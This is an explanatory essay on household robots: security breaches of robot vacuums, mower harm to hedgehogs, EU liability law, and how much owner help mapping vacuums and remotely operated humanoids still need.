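Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television with his family in May 2024 when his Ecovacs Deebot X2 started to sound like a broken-up radio signal. He opened the app and saw a stranger using the robot's remote control and live camera, according to Global News' *Hacked U.S. robot vacuums are yelling racial slurs, chasing pets*, which draws on an investigation by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. He reset his password and restarted the robot, but then a voice began shouting racist abuse through its speaker. That same month, hackers chased a dog around a Los Angeles home with one of these robots and shouted at an owner in El Paso through another.

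Swenson reacted quickly and sensibly, but it didn't work. He knew about the intrusion only because the intruder wanted to be noticed. Someone with the same access who kept quiet could have watched the family all evening. Nobody knows how many vacuums were affected.

The repairs took much longer. That August, Ecovacs told the news site TechCrunch that it would not fix flaws that Giese and other researchers had found, and that users need not "worry excessively". It later said it had no evidence that anyone had hacked owners' accounts or breached its systems. Ecovacs' *Security Advisory* (2024), issued on 19 November, lists corrected software for the X2 and other models. On 17 December, seven months after the intrusions in May, Ecovacs announced a fix for a weak PIN check on the live video feed of its vacuums and robot mowers. It is uncertain whether the intruders used any of these flaws.

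### Thousands of vacuums and no witnesses

In early 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller. The app he built gave him access to nearly 7,000 other people's vacuums in 24 countries, including their live cameras, microphones and maps. He told the news site The Verge, which contacted DJI.

No owner seems to have noticed anything, and it is hard to see how one could have. Keller (2026), a product reviewer, was testing a Romo at home in those weeks and watched it more closely than most ordinary owners would, but learned only afterwards that someone else might have been watching.

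DJI disputes part of the story, saying in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the flaw itself in late January, before two researchers reported it, and that it has no evidence that anyone misused the data. It released one patch on 8 February and another on the 10th. DroneXL (2026) reports that DJI told The Verge it had fixed the flaw, but that Azdoufal showed shortly afterwards that thousands of vacuums were still exposed, because the first patch had not reached all the servers. Owners had nothing to install and no way to check the fix, so they had to rely on DJI's statement, which was wrong for a short time.

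The Romo already held several security certificates from 2025, including one for the European standard ETSI EN 303 645 and the highest rating from the American testing company UL Solutions. The European standard covers basics such as secure updates and the absence of default passwords. These protections are useful, but a vacuum can have all of them while the company's server gives the wrong person access. Such a certificate therefore rules out only some common mistakes.

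A similar flaw in Shark vacuums remained unpatched for longer. On 17 July, James (2026) reported in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* that the company had still not issued a patch after a researcher told it about the flaw in March. Three days later, Mirchandani (2026) wrote in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* that the flaw was still unpatched and affected millions of devices.

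Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) advises households to keep apps and software up to date and to give smart devices their own Wi-Fi network. A separate network helps protect the family's laptops from a compromised vacuum, but it doesn't stop an intruder from using the vacuum's camera. The physical barriers from the earlier Roomba studies work fairly well against that, because an intruder who controls the robot may be able to remove a no-go zone around the bathroom but can't open the bathroom door.

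### When the company fails

iRobot filed for bankruptcy protection on 14 December 2025 and announced that its main manufacturer and lender, the Chinese company Picea, would take it over. Fortune (2025) put iRobot's share of the American robot-vacuum market at 42%, so this mattered to a great many homes. iRobot said that it expected no disruption to its app. Android Authority's *iRobot just filed for bankruptcy* (2025) read this as a promise that held at least until the new owners had taken over entirely. In the worst case, Fortune reported, a Roomba should still work but without an app or cloud connection.

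Without the app, the owner of a mapping vacuum would lose the no-go zones and alerts, and might have to go back to pressing a start button and blocking doorways with chairs. 9to5Mac notes that this had just happened to owners of Neato vacuums, which lost their servers about a month before iRobot's filing. Those vacuums could still clean as well as before, and their owners could not have prevented the disconnection by cleaning the brushes or tidying the floor.

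Owners also had no say in who would get their data. Bloomberg Government's *Roomba Maker Bankruptcy Deal May Pose Security Risk, US Says* reports that two members of the US Congress, Ritchie Torres and Zach Nunn, asked the Treasury on 8 January 2026 to review the takeover. They warned that it could help a foreign power spy on Americans. An owner who chose an American brand partly for its privacy record could find that a different company held the map of their house.

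### Mowers at night

A robot mower can do serious harm without any fault in its software or servers. Hedgehogs are active at night and tend to freeze or roll up when threatened instead of running away. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, ran 18 robot mower models at dead hedgehogs. No model detected a hedgehog without touching it, and none detected the smallest young at all. Some mowers caused severe injuries and others consistently did no damage, so design makes a large difference.

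Anne Berger's *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (2024) documents 370 cases of hedgehogs with cuts, collected over 16 months, or about 23 a month for the whole country. Almost half of the animals died. The true number of cases must be higher, because many injured hedgehogs crawl under a hedge and nobody finds them. Some of the cuts may also have come from strimmers or other tools. Owners of robotic mowers can do little to help with the count, because in the morning they see only a short lawn, a mower on its charging station, and an app showing a completed run.

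Cologne banned robot mowers from running at night in 2024, and other German towns have done the same. Owners are responsible for complying, which they can do in a minute by changing the schedule. Daytime mowing has a drawback, since children and pets use the lawn then, but somebody is more likely to be awake to see what the mower does. The mower may also work better during the day, since dew was one of the things that stopped Verne's mower.

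### Who is legally responsible?

European law asks very little of private owners and increasingly more of makers.

| EU law | When it applies | What it means for household machines |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Definitions since 2 February 2025 | Private users are not "deployers" and have no duty of oversight |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Makers must report attacks and supply security updates |
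| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makers are liable for harm from defects, including software defects |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Mowers must, where relevant, allow remote supervision |

The AI Act requires organisations that deploy a high-risk AI system to assign competent people to oversee it. Its definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional activity. EU data protection law, the GDPR, similarly exempts purely household activities, but that exemption does not cover the manufacturer. In its test agreement, iRobot acknowledged that it was the "controller" of the testers' data, which made it responsible for justifying the collection of that data and keeping it safe.

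The Machinery Regulation comes closest to regulating the kind of supervision owners do. It describes a supervisor who watches an autonomous mobile machine intermittently from a distance. The machine must show this person completely and accurately what it is doing and warn of dangers that need intervention. The supervisor may start it, stop it or send it to a safe position, but nothing else, and only while able to see the area directly or through a camera. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off.

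It is unclear how much of this will apply to household machines. The regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules on radio or low-voltage equipment, which probably exempts connected vacuums. The European Commission's guide to the older machinery rules counts electric garden tools as machinery, so mowers are probably covered. But the requirement applies only "where relevant", and a maker might argue that a small mower in a fenced garden needs no supervisor. A strict reading would be awkward for owners who mow at night, because they can't supervise the mower while asleep. Even a strict reading would do little to protect hedgehogs, since a mower can't send an alert about an animal it can't detect.

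The Cyber Resilience Act deals more directly with what happened to Ecovacs owners. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must now send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and also inform the affected users. Flaws that researchers find in good faith do not trigger this duty, so DJI would probably not have had to report the Romo flaw if, as it says, nobody misused it. From December 2027, makers will have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people can be expected to use the product for a shorter time. A maker that is closing down must warn its users beforehand if it can, but it does not have to keep its servers running, so owners could still lose online features, as Neato's did.

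Under the new Product Liability Directive, someone whose vacuum breaks a mirror because of a defect can claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence. The same applies to damage caused by a bad software update, or by the lack of a security update that the maker should have supplied. Compensation may be reduced if the injured person was partly at fault, so it could matter whether the owner had ignored months of reminders to clean the sensors. Leaked photographs do not in themselves count as damage, so a claim for them would have to rely on data protection law. The directive also does not cover injuries to hedgehogs, because they are nobody's property.

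In the United States, owners depend much more on the company's promises. Cahn told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that Americans lacked Europe's protection against companies storing their data abroad. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China, Venezuela and four other countries. Like the review that Torres and Nunn requested, the rule is meant to protect national security, and it does not give vacuum owners the right to see what the manufacturer has collected.

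## Do more capable machines need less help from their owners?

Makers put maps, cameras and internet connections into household machines partly so that owners would have less to do, and to some extent this has worked. A vacuum that maps the home and steers round objects probably needs less help on each run than an early Roomba, although its map and dock give the owner new jobs. Humanoid robots, which companies have begun to offer for housework, currently need far more help than any vacuum. Much of that help comes from company staff who control the robot remotely, so the owner may not see how much it needs.

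| Machine | Help that has gone | Help that remains | Help that is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-path vacuum (compared with an ordinary vacuum cleaner) | Pushing it over the floor | Emptying the bin; cleaning corners and stairs by hand | Clearing the floor; rescues; carrying it between rooms; blocking doorways |
| Mapping vacuum with a camera (compared with a random-path one) | Carrying it between rooms on one level; blocking doorways with chairs | Some clearing and rescues; cleaning the brushes; lifting it over high thresholds | Correcting the map; drawing zones; washing the dock and changing its water |
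| Humanoid robot (compared with a mapping vacuum) | In principle, picking things up off the floor | Most chores the robot does not know, unless an operator does them | Choosing chores to teach it; booking and approving remote sessions; closing off private rooms |

### What maps and cameras changed

A mapping vacuum can drive to the bedroom by itself if the door is open and the threshold is low enough. Otherwise the owner has to carry it, and some of Zengin's interviewees in Turkey found that lifting it over a threshold can disrupt its map. An early Roomba was easier to move because it had no map, so the owner could simply put it down in the next room.

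Docks have also replaced one job with others. Many now suck the dust out of the robot, and docks for mopping models can wash the mop pads too. The owner no longer has to empty a small bin after each run, but must fill a clean-water tank, empty a dirty-water tank and scrub the tray where the pads drip. In the earlier example of an hour-long run, the owner spent five minutes clearing the floor, four on rescues and three on the brushes. If a camera halves the time spent on clearing and rescues but looking after the dock adds two minutes per run, the total falls only from 12 minutes to 9.5.

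How much the camera helps depends a good deal on how much is on the floor. If the software recognises and avoids 95% of the objects that would otherwise jam the brushes, a robot facing two such objects avoids both in about 90% of runs, but one facing ten avoids them all in only 60% (0.95¹⁰). An owner who picks up eight of the ten therefore still prevents three quarters of the failed runs. Owners who stop tidying because the camera works well lose some of its benefit.

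A robot that avoids an object also misses the floor around it. If it keeps 10 centimetres away from a sock 20 centimetres across, it misses a circle about 40 centimetres wide. Ten socks would leave roughly 1.3 square metres uncleaned, or 6% of a 20-square-metre room. That is much better than a brush that jams in the first ten minutes. But a jam stops the run and triggers an alert, whereas the app may show a run with ten missed patches as complete.

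It is still uncertain how often cameras save owners in ordinary homes from having to free a stuck vacuum. The Danish and Turkish interviews date from 2021 or earlier, when few vacuums had this kind of recognition, and Vrain and colleagues measured cleaning time and energy rather than jams.

### A flat battery that nobody noticed

Xu and colleagues gave families Temi, a wheeled robot with a screen for a face. It could interpret a scene far better than a vacuum needs to, but it still had trouble getting back to its charger. The researchers first visited ten families for 60 to 90 minutes each. Each family chose about five routines, such as brushing teeth before bed, and planned when, where and to whom the robot should speak. The researchers then used the robot to map the home and saved the location of each routine.

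Eight of the families kept the robot for about four days. At the planned time, it drove to a saved place, such as the dining table, and took a picture. A small computer in the home checked the picture for people or relevant objects. If it found any, it sent the picture over the internet to a GPT-4.1 model to check, for example, whether two children were doing their homework together. If they were, the robot suggested that they work separately. The robot gave 49 of its 77 reminders after analysing a picture, and family members called up the other 28 on the screen.

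The robots could not reach other floors and had trouble with carpet. They also got lost when someone moved the charging dock or blocked a hallway. In four of the eight homes, the robot failed to dock properly and its battery ran out without anyone noticing, so the family lost some of their time with the robot. In a fifth home, a technical problem kept the robot on its dock throughout.

The picture analysis also made mistakes. One robot gave a boy a screen-time reminder while he was reading a book with a friend, and another gave a girl a reminder meant for her mother. People noticed these errors straight away because the robot spoke to them, and the errors did not frustrate them much. The boy just told the robot he was reading. Xu and colleagues think families minded the silent navigation failures more than having to help the robot, and they recommend that robots ask for help when they get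 stuck.

The study included only eight families, who had already shown an interest in such research, so it can't show how common these failures would be. The robot was also a prototype, and a finished product should dock more reliably. But people still had to rescue the robot despite its better scene recognition, because docking was a separate problem. A child can put a robot back on its dock in a few seconds if somebody knows it needs doing.

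Household routines also changed, even within four days. One family started eating dinner on the patio, where the robot could hardly remind them to put their phones away. In another family, the daughter fell ill, which changed her mornings and bedtimes and reduced the violin practice the robot was supposed to encourage.

### Can the robot adapt to the household?

A robot that learned from such changes would save its owner from reprogramming it each time. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, tested this in simulated homes. Their robot had to find objects such as glasses, chargers and tablets in a home of eight or nine rooms. For each question, it could check up to three rooms, and it recorded everything it saw there.

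The residents followed their normal routine for 13 days. One of them was then ill at home for ten days, and some objects ended up in different places. For example, a glass that was usually in the kitchen was now more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand. The routine then returned to normal. In a longer run of 50 days, the same person fell ill again on day 32, and nobody told the robot about either illness.

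The simplest method used no language model. It listed the rooms where each object had been seen, latest first, and searched them in that order. In two other methods, a language model wrote notes about the home every night and used them the next day, without access to the original sightings. The last two let the model read the history of sightings, either with notes or without.

| Method | Right room first, all questions | Fall on day 1 of first illness | Fall on day 1 of second illness |
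|---|---|---|---|
| History and notes | 85.6% | 57 points | 29 points |
| History only | 85.2% | 47 points | 25 points |
| List of rooms, latest first | 82.1% | 59 points | 31 points |
| Notes only ("claim store") | 77.0% | 51 points | 48 points |
| Notes only ("playbook") | 76.0% | 66 points | 63 points |

The first column comes from ten households and 2,480 questions per method. The falls in accuracy compare the first day of each illness with the four days before it, and cover only objects that changed rooms. Methods that kept the sightings lost about half as much accuracy in the second illness as in the first, while keeping only the notes hardly reduced the loss. The comparison used three households, with 4 to 11 questions each on the first day of the second illness, so the sizes of the falls are very uncertain. But when Wang and Srivastava deleted every sighting from the first illness,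 the simple list did as badly in the second illness as in the first, which supports their explanation that the old sightings had helped.

The notes failed because they recorded what had changed but not why, much as the first Nest thermostat did when it learned a visitor's preferred temperature. A week after the first illness, the three methods that wrote notes had 426 that placed an object where it had gone during the illness. None mentioned that anybody had been sick, and most gave a time of day or just "always" as the condition.

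An owner could tell the robot the reason, but might have to keep repeating it. In eight further runs, the researchers told the model in one sentence that a resident was sick and staying home. It predicted the next day well, naming a correct room for 47 of 59 questions about that person's things. But in seven of the eight runs, a later nightly update dropped the illness from the notes. One model dropped it the next night, after seeing the resident in the office once.

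Keeping the sightings looks like the better design, and it needs less than 75 kilobytes of storage a day. But it reduces privacy, since a log of a glass on a nightstand all day for ten days is a fairly good record of somebody's illness.

No method worked well on the first day of a new routine. In the ten households, the robot's first choice was right only about a third of the time for objects that had moved because of the illness. Somebody in bed with a fever is likely to want a robot to fetch things, just when this one would be worst at finding them. A real robot could ask where the charger is, and answering would take the owner very little effort. But a real robot would also make mistakes in recognising objects, which the simulated one never did.

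### What home humanoids do alone

The best-known humanoid for the home is NEO, which the Norwegian-American company 1X sells for $20,000 or rents for $499 a month. In its launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night from the first day. For chores it doesn't know, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely while its software learns from the session.

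1X's product page, *NEO*, describes the robot as working "autonomously by default", but this applies only to chores the robot already knows, so an operator could still do most of the housework. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that any task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for NEO alone. Even with an operator, NEO can't handle very heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

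1X's NEO robot did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter (Fortune, 2025). A 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled it as it put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and took water out of the fridge. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that when the New York Times podcast Hard Fork tried NEO, the robot lost its balance and couldn't pick an object up off the floor, and a person again finished the tasks.

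1X has improved the robot since then. AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, a company press release, describes NEO ironing a shirt and opening a sliding door with no examples of either task in its training data. NEO also has new hands with a sense of touch, but Vargas (2026) cautions in *Home robots can already walk* that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can manage everyday chores. A demonstration shows that the robot can do a task at least once, but an owner needs to know how often it succeeds in an unfamiliar kitchen.

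Paying owners can't yet say whether more capable machines need less help. In July 2026, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected the first NEO humanoids to reach American homes at the end of the year, and the accounts published so far come from reporters who tried one briefly. The closest thing to an owner's report is about a heavier humanoid. Alvy (2026), in *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»*, summarises a talk by Emily Kate Genatowski, a historian who lived with one for a year. The robot weighed 60 kilograms and destroyed crockery, and no company would insure it.

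Nearly anyone can free a robot vacuum from under a chair, but many people could not safely lift a 30-kilogram robot that has fallen in a hallway, let alone a 60-kilogram one. People who want a humanoid because housework is physically hard for them would be among the least able to lift one.

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, offers humanoid robots as a cleaning service instead of selling them. Visits began in late July 2026 at $30 an hour, in a pilot that CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes as open to 1,000 households. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that a person at a central location operates each robot and decides when to let it do something by itself. Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, said that vacuuming already worked pretty well and that wiping the kitchen counter was doable.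 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, said he would be very surprised if the robots could do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house.

PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau also requires an adult to stay home for the whole visit. That adult may be free to read a book instead of supervising the robot, but can't leave for work while it runs, the way a Roomba owner could in 2010.

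### When somebody else is steering

When a remote operator helps a robot fold a sweater, the owner sees only the robot and could naturally conclude that it can fold sweaters on its own.

The owner would learn little from the results. Suppose one robot can finish 40% of its chores alone and another can finish 80%. For each robot, an operator takes over the remaining chores and succeeds 95% of the time.

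Weaker robot: 40% + 0.95 × 60% = 97%

Stronger robot: 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 99%

Over 50 chores, the owner would see one or two failures with the weaker robot and perhaps one with the stronger. The difference would become obvious only when no operator was available, when the weaker robot would succeed 40% of the time and the stronger 80%. This could happen because the internet connection was down, the company had cut its staff, or the owner didn't want a stranger looking round the bedroom.

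Remote operation can still be a good service, and an owner who wants clean dishes may not care whether a person or software controls the robot's arms. The difference matters when the owner is deciding whether to leave the robot alone with a toddler, because a person with a good view of the room might stop for the child when the robot's own software might not. It also matters when the owner is deciding whether to pay $20,000 for a machine that may still be in use after the company stops providing operators.

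1X makes its operators fairly easy to notice. According to Компьютерра, they connect only at the agreed time and with the owner's permission, and a ring on the robot's head lights up during the session. Owners can declare rooms off limits and have the software blur people. The owner can tell that somebody is connected, but not how much of the work the software did during the session. Tau's customers also know about the operators but have the same difficulty, because control can pass back and forth between operator and software within a single visit.

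People who watch a video have much less information. Goldberg told ABC7 that viewers can't know whether a company has sped up its footage, put a person behind the scenes or arranged the room so that the robot works. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers on 28 October. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous, one was partly labelled and five had no label. The tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check. This is a small count by a little-known site, and a missing label doesn't mean that a person was controlling the robot.

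A writer in The Robot Report argues that 1X needs to be open about when a person controls its robots. The company could go further and have its app show, after each chore, how many minutes the robot worked alone and how many an operator controlled it. This would take little extra work, because the company's systems must already register when an operator takes over. An owner who saw the operator's share of the laundry fall from 90% to 20% over six months would have good evidence that the robot had learned something.

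### The jobs that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which nobody has planned as a job.

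Operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge explains why people do both badly. After about half an hour, even a motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens. People who rarely control the process by hand also lose their skill and their feel for what it is doing. When they have to take over, something out of the ordinary has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than before, and the most reliable systems may require the most training.

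The point about attention fits household machines well. Most Atlanta households had stopped watching their Roombas by the sixth month, and in four of the homes Xu and colleagues visited, nobody noticed the battery running out. The point about skill fits less well, because people don't forget how to use an ordinary vacuum cleaner when a robot usually does the floor, and pulling a sock out of a brush takes no training. They can, however, lose knowledge of their particular machine. A vacuum that runs daily and gets stuck on one run in four needs about 91 rescues a year, so its owner soon learns where in the house it gets stuck. One that gets stuck on one run in a hundred needs fewer than four. Most people would much rather own that one, but they may have to search the app for how to restore the map each time.

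A machine can save its owner a great deal of work and still confirm Bainbridge's argument, which is about how hard each intervention is, not how many there are. Humanoids may confirm it more clearly than vacuums. With NEO and Tau, many of the difficult cases go to a trained remote operator, but the owner is left with the jobs that neither the robot nor the operator will do, such as lifting a hot pan.

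Better machines can report some of their own failures, so owners don't need to watch for those, but a robot with a flat battery can't send a message. Bainbridge raised the same problem with alarms, asking who would notice when the alarm itself had stopped working. A fairly simple solution is for the robot to send a signal every few minutes while it has power. If the signals stop, the maker's server or another device in the home alerts the owner. This would probably have saved the four families much of the time they lost.

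That still leaves the failures a machine doesn't detect. Suppose ten runs in a hundred fail and the software reports eight of them. Two of the 92 runs without an alert have failed, so an owner who checked after every one would inspect the floor 46 times for each failure found. Skipping those checks is sensible when the worst outcome is some dust, but would be less so with a robot that handed out medicine, which Tau's robots don't do.

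Bainbridge also warned that an automatic system can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and recommended making such systems' failures obvious. A mapping vacuum with an ageing battery can recharge halfway through a run, resume where it stopped and still show a complete map, so the owner notices nothing until the run no longer finishes before everyone gets home. A message that the same rooms now take two charges instead of one would alert the owner months earlier.
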